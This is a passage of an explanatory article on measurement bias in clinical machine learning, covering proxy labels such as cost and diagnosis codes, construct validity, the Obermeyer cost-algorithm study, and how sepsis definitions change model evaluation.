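# Measurement bias in clinical machine learning: when labels and features are proxies for what they are meant to measure

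## What measurement bias is and how it enters a clinical model

Clinical prediction models use a patient's health record to estimate the likelihood that the patient has or will develop a condition. Developers build many of them with machine learning, in which an algorithm searches many past records for patterns associated with a recorded outcome. The finished model applies those patterns to new patients. Measurement bias is systematic error that arises because recorded quantities differ from what they are meant to measure. A recorded diagnosis is a proxy for disease, a bill is a proxy for the care someone needed, and body mass index is a proxy for body fat. Each proxy can be inaccurate, and the inaccuracy is often greater in some groups of patients than in others.

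Suppose a 61-year-old woman has early chronic kidney disease, with few symptoms, and only laboratory tests would reveal it. She sees a doctor twice a year about her back, but nobody orders the tests, so her record contains no kidney diagnosis. A developer trains a model to predict kidney disease from records like hers. The training data labels her as healthy, so her age, blood pressure and infrequent visits all become slight evidence against the disease. One such record among a hundred thousand has little effect, but if doctors have failed to test thousands of similar patients, the model will give the next one a low score, and a doctor who trusts that score has one more reason not to order the tests. The missing diagnosis also distorts the model's evaluation, because a high score for this woman would be correct but would be counted as a false alarm.

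The kidney disease here is the construct, which is what we want to know but often can't observe directly. The recorded diagnosis is a proxy, a recorded quantity that people use in place of the construct. Proxies enter a model both as the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, and as features, the recorded inputs it uses to predict that outcome. Checking a proxy requires a reference standard, the best available measurement of the construct. For kidney disease, that might be laboratory tests for every patient in a sample, whether or not anyone suspected illness. Such checks are expensive and slow, which is usually why people used the proxy in the first place.

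Developers commonly judge a model by its calibration and its AUROC. Calibration is agreement between predicted risk and the observed frequency of the label. In a well-calibrated model, about one in five patients with a predicted risk of 20% should have a positive label. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Both compare predictions with the label, so neither measures how well the model predicts the construct unless someone has collected a reference standard.

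### The recorded rate of a disease

Let Y* be the true condition, 1 for a patient who has the disease and 0 for one who does not. Let Y be the recorded label and G the patient's group, such as sex, race or type of insurance. Within group g, π_g is the true prevalence. The detection rate s_g, which epidemiologists call the sensitivity of the label, is the share of people with the disease whose record contains the diagnosis. The specificity c_g is the share of people without the disease whose record does not contain the diagnosis.

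A patient can acquire a positive label in two ways. Either she has the disease and someone recorded it, which happens with probability s_g × π_g, or she does not have it and the record is wrong, which happens with probability (1 − c_g) × (1 − π_g). Nobody can be in both situations, so the probabilities add:

P(Y = 1 | G = g) = s_g × π_g + (1 − c_g) × (1 − π_g)

*Information bias*, from the World Health Organization's cancer agency (IARC), uses the same formula to adjust results from studies in which some participants are misclassified.

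Suppose that 10% of the people in each of two groups have kidney disease and that specificity is 99% in both, but that doctors detect 90% of cases in group A and 60% in group B. The recorded rates are then 9.9% and 6.9%. A model perfectly calibrated to these records in each group will predict those rates as the average risk, so group B will appear healthier even though it is equally ill. If the true prevalence in group B rises to 13%, above group A's, its recorded rate is still only 8.7%, below group A's.

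False positives matter most when a disease is rare. At a true prevalence of 1%, with a detection rate of 80% and a specificity of 98%, the recorded prevalence is 2.8%, and about seven in ten patients recorded as having the disease do not have it.

### Random, systematic and differential error

Measurement error can be random or systematic, and the two have very different effects. Random error scatters readings around the true value, as when a patient's blood pressure varies from one day to the next. Systematic error shifts readings in one direction. Hutcheon, Chiolero and Hanley (2010), in *Random measurement error and regression dilution bias*, give the example of an arm cuff of the wrong size. Averaging many readings from such a cuff will not recover the true blood pressure.

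Measurement error is non-differential if it has the same size and direction in every group of patients, and differential if it depends on the group or on another relevant variable. IARC notes that women who work night shifts may be less likely to attend breast cancer screening, so a study of night work and breast cancer could miss more tumours among them than among other women. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives an example from outside medicine, citing research on the heights that people state on dating websites. The error is systematic because both men and women exaggerate, and differential because men do so more often and by more.

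Random error in a continuous label averages out in a large enough dataset. Hutcheon and colleagues work through four imaginary patients whose heart muscle mass rises by exactly 1 unit for each additional unit of blood pressure. When they add random errors of 20 units to the heart measurement, the fitted slope stays at 1.00. Its standard error rises from 0 to 0.89, but adding more patients would reduce it.

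Noise in a feature, by contrast, flattens the slope. In the same example, random errors of 10 units in blood pressure reduce the slope to 0.71, and errors of 20 units reduce it to 0.38. The noise spreads out the blood pressure readings but not the heart measurements, so the best-fitting line is flatter. In general, noise multiplies the slope by the ratio of the variance of the true values to the variance of the noisy ones. A larger sample doesn't change that ratio, so it only makes the estimate "more precisely wrong", as Hutcheon and colleagues put it. They also cite a study of home blood pressure readings, in which the hazard of cardiovascular disease rose by 2.0% per unit of pressure when researchers used a single reading and by 3.5% when they averaged eight. Compounded over 20 units, the first rate raises the hazard by about 50% and the second about doubles it.

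When a model has several features, noise in a variable can lead researchers to overestimate a relation as well as underestimate it, as *Random measurement error* (Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues, 2018) shows with three cardiovascular examples. If blood pressure is noisy and age is not, for instance, a model may attribute part of the effect of blood pressure to age.

For prediction, as opposed to explanation, the flattened slope is the right one to use if future readings are as noisy as past ones, and the only loss is accuracy. If the noise differs, the slope will be wrong. A model fitted to single readings will understate the risk of patients with high blood pressure at a clinic that averages eight readings per patient, and its slope will be too steep for a group with unusually noisy readings.

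Yes/no labels do not average out either, because their errors cannot cancel within a patient. For someone with the disease the only possible error is a missing diagnosis; for someone without it, a spurious one. Rearranging the formula shows what this does when s and c are the same for everyone:

recorded rate = (1 − c) + (s + c − 1) × true rate

Label error multiplies any difference in true risk by s + c − 1. With a detection rate of 60% and a specificity of 99%, patients whose true risks are 10% and 20% have recorded rates of 6.9% and 12.8%. The gap between them falls from 10 percentage points to about 6, and adding more records does not correct this. As long as s + c exceeds 1, a patient at higher true risk still has the higher recorded rate, so a model trained on such labels can rank patients correctly even though its percentages are off. Differential error can reverse this order. In the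 kidney example, group B, with a true prevalence of 13%, ranks below group A, with 10%.

Random measurement error can also bias labels that come from a cut-off. Grellety and Golden (2016), in *The Effect of Random Error on Diagnostic Accuracy*, simulated surveys of child malnutrition and found that purely random measurement errors inflate the reported prevalence. Far more children are just on the healthy side of the cut-off than just on the malnourished side, so more are misclassified as malnourished than as healthy. For example, if the true measurements are normally distributed and the cut-off is two standard deviations below the mean, about 2.3% of children truly fall below it. Adding random error with a standard deviation half that of the true measurements raises the reported figure to 3.7%.

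### Three routes into the data

This field relies most on the account of measurement bias in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, by the MIT computer scientists Suresh and Guttag (2019). They list seven sources of harm in the life of a machine-learning system. One is measurement bias, which enters the data by three routes.

One way measurement bias can enter is through a measurement process that varies between groups. Their example is a company that counts workers' errors as a proxy for the quality of their work but watches one factory more closely than the rest. Inspectors find more errors there, which seems to justify watching it even more closely. A health system that screens some of its patients routinely and tests others only when they complain would produce the same pattern in diagnoses.

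Measurement bias can also arise when data quality varies between groups, even if the procedure is nominally the same. "Diagnosed with condition X" is a common proxy for "has condition X", but clinicians diagnose some groups less accurately than others. Suresh and Guttag write in an earlier version of the paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), that doctors more often misdiagnose or fail to diagnose women with conditions whose symptoms include self-reported pain.

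These two routes are hard to distinguish from the data alone, because a clinic that seldom tests and a doctor who misreads symptoms both produce a low detection rate s_g. The remedy is more testing in the first case and better diagnosis in the second.

The remaining way measurement bias enters is through a prediction task that oversimplifies the construct. A university that wants successful students may train a model to predict their grades, which leaves out every other kind of success. A well-known example in health care is the use of cost as a label for health need. The cost records may be accurate and still be a poor measure of how ill someone is.

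If a continuous label contains only random noise, a model's parameters will converge, given enough data, to those that correct measurements would have produced. This fails for noisy features, as the blood pressure example shows, and for misclassified yes/no labels. The earlier version is therefore wrong to claim that it holds for all random measurement noise.

### Why more data of the same kind may not help

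Suresh and Guttag use two imaginary colleagues to distinguish a sampling problem from a proxy problem. A medical researcher trains a model on hospital records to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more cases among women. She suspects that it had too few examples of women who had heart attacks, so she adds more, and the model improves. Her co-worker, who is hiring laboratory technicians, trains a model on people's ratings of past candidates and finds that it rates women lower. He also adds many more examples of women, but the model doesn't change because the new ratings come from the same source as the old ones.

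Suresh and Guttag formalize this by describing a dataset as the result of separate steps. One step selects people from the population, and another turns each person's true characteristics into recorded features and labels. Collecting more data changes the selection but not the recording step, so errors in recording remain. In the kidney example, 1,000 records from group B would give a recorded rate of 6.9%, with a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. A million records would shrink the standard error to 0.03 points, but the recorded rate would stay around 6.9%, below the true prevalence of 10%.

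More records of women therefore helped the researcher only because the heart attack labels were right. If the hospital's doctors had missed many heart attacks in women, those women would have been recorded as healthy in her new data, and she would have had the same problem as her co-worker.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared the effects of underrepresentation and label bias. They trained models to find disease on a public collection of chest X-rays and measured the gap between men and women in the true positive rate, the share of positive cases that the model catches. With the original data, the gap was 0.01. It rose to 0.06 when they removed every woman from the training set. When they kept the women but changed 20% of their positive labels to negative, it rose to 0.09, and when they changed all of those labels, it reached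 0.48. The results were similar for photographs of skin conditions. The gap between patients with light and dark skin rose from 0.09 to 0.11 when they removed all dark-skinned patients from the training set, and to 0.16 when they instead changed 20% of those patients' positive labels to negative.

The effect did not appear in every dataset; in one on employment, for example, the same 20% of wrong labels made no measurable difference. Ceccon and colleagues explain the variation by how well a model can infer group membership from the features. A model can recognise a patient's sex from a chest X-ray almost perfectly, so it can learn a lower disease rate just for women. When a model can infer little about group membership, the errors spread across all groups. The researchers left the test set's labels unchanged, so the results show only the harm from the errors they added, beyond any harm from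 errors already in the original labels.

### Construct validity

Social scientists have long had to judge whether a proxy is good enough, because intelligence and social class are no easier to observe than health need. Jacobs and Wallach brought their approach to computer science. They distinguish reliability, whether repeated measurement gives similar results, from construct validity, whether the measurement captures what it claims to. Reliability is not enough, because the record of the woman with kidney disease will be blank every time someone checks it, even though she is ill.

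Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. Face validity requires only that the values look plausible, and a kidney diagnosis passes easily because most people who have one are ill. Content validity requires the proxy to cover the whole construct and nothing else. A diagnosis falls short because it depends on whether someone ordered a test as well as on the state of the kidneys. Diagnoses also have poor discriminant validity if they follow the number of clinic visits more closely than illness can explain, because they then partly measure access to care.

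Convergent validity is agreement with other, established measures of the same construct. Jacobs and Wallach warn that it gives a false sense of security when those measures share the proxy's flaw. For example, comparing one hospital's diagnoses with another's would reveal little if doctors at both hospitals leave the same kinds of patients untested.

Predictive validity is the extent to which a measure predicts related facts that played no part in constructing it. For example, one could check whether patients without a kidney diagnosis go on to need dialysis more often in group B than in group A. Predictive validity is the aspect most easily confused with how well a model performs on records held back from training, which developers routinely test. Those records carry the same labels as the training data, so the test shows how well the model predicts the label but does not check the label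 itself. Hypothesis validity is close to predictive validity, and concerns whether the measure supports what researchers already believe about the construct. Consequential validity covers what happens to people when an institution acts on the measurements.

Jacobs and Wallach treat a proxy's validity as a matter of degree, which people have to argue for with evidence. The same diagnosis label could work well for forecasting how many diagnosed patients a clinic will treat next year but be useless for finding patients who have not been diagnosed.

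Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* that construct validity does not address whether the construct is the ethically appropriate target. This point overlaps with consequential validity more than they acknowledge. They also warn, more convincingly, that a model can be accurate and pass formal fairness tests while its label reflects who went untested.

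## Health care cost as a label for health need

The best-documented case of a poor label in medicine is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) could trace the cause because they had data that outside researchers rarely see: the algorithm's features, label and scores, and the patients' later costs and health.

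The extra help came from "high-risk care management" programs, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. These programs are expensive, so health systems rely on algorithms to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

### Equal costs, unequal illness

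Obermeyer and colleagues studied insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Of these, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White with no other race or ethnicity. The algorithm used one year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs in the next. Its features were age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed past costs. Its developers had deliberately left out race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors, who considered whether to enroll them.

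At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. These counts rely on diagnosis codes, which are proxies too, so the researchers also compared test results and vital signs. At the same score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over the past few months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using other studies, the researchers calculated that differences of this size correspond to mortality differences of 7.6% and 30%, respectively. Black patients also had worse kidney function, more severe anemia and higher cholesterol.

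Black and White patients with the same score differed in illness but had nearly the same costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked the algorithm's calibration against cost, the label it was trained to predict, would have found it nearly the same for both groups. Adding race to the features could have corrected the remaining 3% to 4% difference in cost, but would have left most of the difference in illness.

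### Why accurate cost predictions understate illness

Cost depends on the care a patient receives as well as on the care she needs. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' costs were $1,801 lower per year than White patients' costs. The difference was $1,144 among patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

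Insured patients can still face barriers to care. Obermeyer and colleagues point to transport, work, child care and the relationship between doctors and patients. They cite a trial by Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2018), who randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Patients assigned to Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care.

A simplified example shows how lower spending can bias a health score. Suppose that each chronic condition adds $4,000 to a patient's yearly costs, but that a Black patient costs $1,800 less than an equally ill White patient. With three conditions, the White patient costs $12,000 and the Black patient $10,200, so an accurate cost model gives the Black patient a lower score for the same level of illness. Black patients with a score of $12,000 would have 3.45 conditions on average, almost half a condition more than White patients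 with the same score.

More generally, let b be the cost of each condition, d the shortfall in spending on Black patients and r the predicted cost. If predictions are calibrated for cost in both groups, the average number of conditions at score r is:

White patients: r / b

Black patients: (r + d) / b

The difference is d / b at every score. More data or a better algorithm will not reduce it, because b and d describe the health system rather than the model. A score that gave equally ill patients the same value would have to overestimate Black patients' costs relative to White patients' by d. As long as spending on equally ill patients differs between the groups, no score can be equally calibrated across them for both cost and health.

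The $4,000 figure for each additional condition is close to what the study's averages imply. Black patients had 0.70 more conditions than White patients and cost $902 more. Without the $1,801 shortfall, they would have cost about $2,700 more, or roughly $3,900 per additional condition. The model is too simple for the sickest patients, though, because it predicts a gap of half a condition and the observed gap at the 97th percentile was a whole condition.

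Leaving out race did not prevent any of this. Past costs and procedures were among the features, and they already reflected the lower spending.

### How many patients the score passed over

To estimate the effect on access to the program, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced White patients above the threshold with Black patients below it who had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. In the sample of about 100,000 patient-years, this is an increase from about 530 to about 1,400 of the top 3,000 patient-years.

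The 46.5% figure measures how unequal the two groups were at the threshold, and it overstates what a better label could achieve. The simulation swapped patients in only one direction, so a very sick White patient below the threshold never displaced a healthier patient above it. It also used health conditions from the year being predicted, which would not be available to any model at the time of prediction.

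A second experiment is a better guide. The researchers trained three new models in the same way and on the same features, again without race, but gave each a different label. The labels were total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. Among patients held back from training, they then looked at the 3% with the highest scores from each model.

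| Label | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of avoidable costs in top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in top 3% | Black patients in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting its own label but was also of some use for predicting the others. The model of chronic conditions captured almost as many avoidable costs as the model of total cost did. The racial make-up of the top group varied much more, with the share of Black patients nearly doubling from the total cost model to the chronic conditions model. Obermeyer and colleagues use the term label choice bias for the difference between an ideal prediction, which nobody can observe, and the prediction of a model trained on an available label. Comparing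 the groups that two labels select can show that the choice of label matters, but which label is better depends on the purpose of the program.

### What doctors corrected

Doctors reviewed patients who scored above the 55th percentile, so the score alone did not determine who enrolled. Their judgment had little effect on the share of enrolled patients who were Black. That share was 19.2%, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had filled the same number of places from each percentile of the score at random, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each percentile would have raised the share to 26.9%.

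Doctors also did not find sicker patients than the random draw would have. The patients who enrolled accounted for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.4% for the random draw and 6.4% for selection by predicted health. Doctors had information from health records and insurance claims, so they could in principle have noticed which patients were sicker than their scores implied. However, administrative rules and clinic location also affected enrollment, so these figures do not reflect doctors' judgment alone.

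### The case for predicting cost

Cost was a reasonable label. One purpose of the program was to save money, and patients with the highest future costs might offer the greatest savings. Insurers already hold detailed records of cost, while health has many dimensions and no single measure. Using cost was also standard practice. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost. A developer who switched to a health label would probably have done worse in that comparison, since the model trained to predict chronic conditions in the experiment was less accurate at predicting cost.

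But the financial argument supports predicting avoidable cost better than total cost. Evidence reviewed by Obermeyer and colleagues suggests that care management works mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital. It increases spending on primary care and help at home, and does not reduce spending overall. A hospital that wanted only to save money would have reason to predict emergency visits and hospital stays. In the experiment, changing the label from total cost to avoidable cost raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

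Chronic conditions are also an imperfect label. A simple count gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as heart failure and omits undiagnosed conditions. More fundamentally, neither cost nor illness measures how much a patient would benefit from the program, which is a causal question about how the same person would fare with and without the extra help. Health systems avoid this question by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

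After the researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same features and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of cost and health. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the disparity, although the test was somewhat biased toward the new index because health was both part of the index and the measure of its success.

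### Patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades

Labels can also reproduce the limits of expert judgment. In *Algorithms Can Fight Bias*, Obermeyer describes a 2021 study of knee arthritis that he wrote with four colleagues. Earlier research had found that Black patients report more knee pain than White patients whose X-rays look equally bad. Many researchers concluded that the additional pain came from outside the knee, for instance from stress. That conclusion assumes that doctors grade the damage equally well in everyone. The usual scale, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, dates from 1957 and grew out of studies of coal miners in Lancashire, England. A model trained to reproduce radiologists' grades would also miss whatever the grades leave out.

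The team instead trained a neural network to predict, from a knee X-ray alone, how much pain the patient reported in that knee. Radiologists' grades and other readings of the images served only as secondary labels, to help the network learn medically relevant features. The data came from 4,172 Americans who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. The team trained and tuned the network on 2,877 of them and tested it on the other 1,295.

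On a pain scale of 0 to 100, Black patients in the test group scored 10.6 points worse than other patients, nearly all of whom were White. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same radiologists' grade, so the grade explained only 9% of it. The gap was 6.1 points among patients with the same prediction from the network, so the network explained 43%. The network also explained 32% of the gap in pain between lower- and higher-income patients, compared with 16% for the grade.

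This suggests that part of the unexplained pain has a cause visible in the knee. But if a network can infer a patient's race from an X-ray, it can also predict more pain for Black patients without detecting any damage. Differences between hospitals or X-ray machines could have a similar effect. Dartmouth Health describes research in which models reading knee X-rays used these differences to make medically meaningless predictions, such as whether someone drinks beer. When the researchers tried to remove one misleading pattern, the models learned others.

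The pain researchers tested for these problems. Their network predicted pain within each racial group as well as between groups, and they found no sign that it relied on features peculiar to one recruitment site. They got a more persuasive result by retraining the network without any Black patients. That version could not have learned that Black patients report more pain, yet it still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse groups explained 4.9 times as much on average. Inferring race could explain some of the difference between those two figures, but it is unlikely to explain the 2.3-fold figure.

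Even so, the network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between individual knees, compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers could not identify which features of the knee it used. But if surgeons considered knee replacement only for patients with both severe pain and severe arthritis, measuring severity with the network instead of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. Nobody in the study received surgery on this basis, so it does not show whether those patients would have benefited.

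### Accurate records of the wrong thing

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, describe the general problem of training a model to predict A, the proxy, while hoping it will predict B, the construct. They argue that such models can reproduce racial bias and extend it to many more decisions, and that this bias is harder to detect than other kinds. Researchers found the bias in the cost algorithm only when they compared its scores with patients' health.

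Health care cost and health need are plainly different variables. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, argues that a label can be the wrong target even when it has the right name and contains no errors. Tal's main example is a 1995 project in which the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at highest risk. Their neural network predicted deaths well, with an AUROC of 0.86, but another algorithm trained on the same data predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

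Doctors probably treated pneumonia patients with asthma more aggressively, often sending them straight to intensive care, which would explain why they died less often than other patients. The death records were correct and the prediction was accurate, but a hospital that used it to decide on admissions might have sent home patients like those who had survived because of intensive treatment. The label recorded deaths under the care patients actually received, while doctors wanted to know who would be at risk if everyone received the same care.

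Tal calls this mismatch between the label and the target variable, as decision-makers define it, target specification bias. A patient's characteristics affect her treatment, and both affect her outcome. A model trained on actual outcomes learns the two effects together, but a doctor choosing a treatment wants to separate them, which means asking about a counterfactual, a situation that did not occur. The same applies to diagnosis. Biopsies may identify skin cancer reliably, but Black patients in the United States are typically diagnosed at a later stage, so biopsy records may contain too few of their early cancers. The doctor wants to know what a timely and equally reliable diagnosis would have found.

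On this account, the cost label was the wrong target for allocating care. Actual cost is the right target for an insurer setting next year's budget, but a more suitable one here would be what patients would cost if equally ill people had equal access to treatment. Nobody can observe costs, deaths or diagnoses in a situation that never happened, so estimating them requires assumptions about why patients received different care. Someone must also decide which hypothetical situation matters, and better records cannot settle that choice. For the pneumonia patients, the risk of death with standard hospital treatment and the risk at home are different targets, and the second is closer to the decision the hospital faced.

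### When the available data sets the target

Developers sometimes know that their label is wrong and use it anyway. In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten papers, published between January 2023 and June 2024, about decision support tools that read free text in health records. For each tool, they worked out what it would have to predict to meet its stated clinical goal, then compared this with the label the developers had used. In three of the ten, the label did not match the goal, and in all three the developers had taken the label from a dataset they already had.

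Abdel-Hafez and colleagues (2023) wanted to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by a hospital's official criteria for urgency. They trained their model on past decisions that had not always followed those criteria, because relabeling the records would have taken too long. De Hond and colleagues (2024) wanted to find depression earlier in patients receiving cancer treatment, since doctors often overlook it. Their labels came from those doctors' records, so patients with unrecognized depression counted as healthy. Fudickar and colleagues (2024) wanted to recommend the best treatment for lower back pain, but their data showed only which treatment each patient had been referred to, not whether it worked.

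All three teams acknowledged these problems. They continued because the data could still serve other goals, such as automating a process, measuring whether an additional source of data improved predictions, or making a scientific contribution. Kernahan and colleagues accept that such work can be useful, but object to how the papers summarized it. In their abstract, Fudickar and colleagues referred to "suggesting optimal treatments", which their model could not do. The other two summaries were accurate but left out the most important limitation. A hospital that read only the abstracts could easily have misunderstood what the tools predicted.

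Ten papers from one area of the field cannot show how common the problem is. The reviewers also relied on what each paper disclosed, without access to the full datasets, so they could have missed invalid labels in the other seven. Their main recommendation is to start with the clinical goal and pay for the data it requires. The knee study shows why developers seldom do this. As Obermeyer points out in his presentation, every hospital has X-rays with radiologists' interpretations, but X-rays linked to patients' own reports of pain are much harder to find.

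Commercial developers have been slow to change as well. In written testimony to the US Senate Finance Committee, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) said that many of the biased algorithms he and his colleagues had studied were still in use, and that companies were still selling cost predictions as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". He added that the harm extends beyond Black patients to poorer, rural and less-educated people who face barriers to care. He discussed the industry's progress again in a June 2026 podcast interview, KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), which emphasized that AI's usefulness and fairness depend on the context surrounding the data.

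Obermeyer proposed to the Senate that public insurance programs such as Medicare should pay for an algorithm only if its developer states exactly what it predicts, and if it predicts that target accurately in independent data, both overall and in protected groups. Companies would not have to reveal how their algorithms work. They could still sell a model that predicts cost, but they could not present it as predicting health need. Obermeyer disclosed an interest in such testing, as a co-founder of Dandelion Health, which offers a free service for evaluating algorithms.

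## Diagnosis codes and rule-based definitions as labels

Developers who want to predict illness instead of cost usually use diagnosis codes as labels. These are entries from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) that hospitals and clinics attach to a patient's visits, largely for billing. A code is a more direct measure of illness than a bill is, but there are several steps between the illness and the code. Someone notices a symptom and sees a doctor, who decides what is wrong and writes a note. The doctor or a professional coder then translates the note into a code. Later, a researcher writes a rule for which codes or test results qualify a patient as a case.

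### From symptom to code

Patients with a disease can be missed at every step that leads to a diagnosis code. People who never see a doctor have no record, and a doctor who orders no tests may find nothing to diagnose. Even a correct code can have a misleading date. The date on a diabetes code is the day a doctor diagnosed the disease, not the day it began (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018, *Biases in electronic health record data*). Payment rules also influence codes. The same paper cites research in which clinics recorded far more new depression-related diagnoses when they had a financial incentive to screen for depression.

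Thomas-Rüddel, Rose and colleagues (2025), in *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis*, measured the later steps for sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Study physicians reviewed 10,334 charts from ten German hospitals and found 1,310 cases of severe sepsis. After weighting the sample to represent all the hospitals' patients, the researchers calculated that the treating doctors had named sepsis somewhere in the chart in 49.7% of cases. Coders had assigned a severe sepsis code to 56.2% of the named cases and 5.5% of the others. The detection rate of the code is therefore:

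0.497 × 0.562 + 0.503 × 0.055 = 0.307, or 30.7%

Even if coders had caught every case that doctors had named as sepsis, the detection rate would have been only 52%. Most of the remaining cases were missed earlier, when doctors did not recognize sepsis or did not write the word. *Sepsis in silico* explains that coders follow official coding guidelines, not clinical criteria, so they may miss a case if the doctor mentions only the infection or writes "SIRS" (systemic inflammatory response syndrome).

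The coded cases were not typical. Patients whose charts named sepsis had an average of 3.7 failing organs, compared with 2.3 for the rest, and fewer of them had pneumonia (49% against 65%). A model trained on these codes would overestimate how severe sepsis is and underestimate how often it is a complication of pneumonia. The ten hospitals belonged to networks for sepsis research and quality improvement, so coding elsewhere may well be worse. *Validation of a software application using electronic health records for automatic detection* cites a study in which 4.1% of hospital patients had sepsis according to their records but only 1.0% according to their codes.

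### Missing codes and wrong codes

Sepsis is an unusually hard case, but codes for more familiar diseases also miss many patients. *Difference in outcome event coverage between insurance-based and hospital-based databases* cites a study that checked codes against patient records in four Japanese hospitals. The last column gives the positive predictive value, the share of patients with the code who have the condition.

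| Condition | Detection rate | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 68.8% | 97.5% | 75.9% |
| Stroke and related disease | 50.0% | 98.9% | 86.4% |
| Heart attack | 52.2% | 99.7% | 92.3% |

Of the patients with a heart attack code, 92% had had a heart attack, but nearly half of the patients who had heart attacks did not have the code. A researcher who checked only the charts of coded patients, which takes less work, would have missed these uncoded cases and thought the label excellent.

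Patients sometimes receive diagnosis codes for diseases they don't have. *Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement* (Kang, Tseng and Wei, 2026) checked codes for 23 chronic conditions at the University of California, Los Angeles. The average positive predictive value was 90%, but it was 75% for osteoporosis and 63% for an overactive thyroid. The study reviewed only about 20 charts per condition for this measure, so the true value for osteoporosis could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. Wrong codes can arise because many electronic record systems require a diagnosis with every order, and the ICD has no code for a disease that a doctor wants to rule out. A doctor who orders a bone scan may therefore enter "osteoporosis" before anyone knows the result.

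Researchers often try to remove such errors by requiring two codes instead of one. In the Los Angeles data, this raised the average positive predictive value from 90% to 94% but excluded an average of 38% of the patients with at least one code. The loss ranged from 17% for blood cancers, which many specialists code repeatedly, to 65% for colon polyps, which a doctor may remove and not record again. For osteoporosis, the stricter rule removed 28% of the patients without improving accuracy. Requiring two codes also favors people who see doctors often, since each visit is another chance to receive the second code.

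### One model, three definitions of sepsis

The rule researchers use to define a condition can change how well a model appears to perform, even when the model and the patients stay the same. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic records. They ran it on 198,494 hospital encounters in one Massachusetts health system, without showing clinicians its predictions, and scored it against three standard definitions of sepsis.

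| Definition and usual purpose | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Median time from arrival to onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 (research) | 2.9% | 0.89 | 4.1 hours |
| SEP-1 (hospital quality reporting) | 1.2% | 0.94 | 5.8 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event (public health surveillance) | 2.0% | 0.85 | 1.7 hours |

The health system had trained the model on Sepsis-3, but the model's AUROC was highest for SEP-1. Two papers using different definitions could therefore report AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.85 for the same model. Even papers that all use Sepsis-3 can label patients differently, because researchers implement it in different ways. *Rare Event Early Detection* (2026) also argues that Sepsis-3 suits trauma patients poorly.

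### Labels computed from the features

Rules that compute the label from measurements don't depend on a coder, but if those measurements are also features, a model can score almost perfectly by relearning the rule. Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023) describe this problem in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* and cite a review of 22 sepsis prediction studies, all but one of which used a rule such as Sepsis-3 to create the labels.

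Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection together with worsening organ function. Clinicians measure organ function with the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points. The liver's points depend only on bilirubin, a pigment that a healthy liver clears from the blood. A patient gets 0 points for a level up to 1.2 mg/dl, 1 point up to 1.9, 2 points up to 5.9, 3 points up to 11.9 and 4 points above that.

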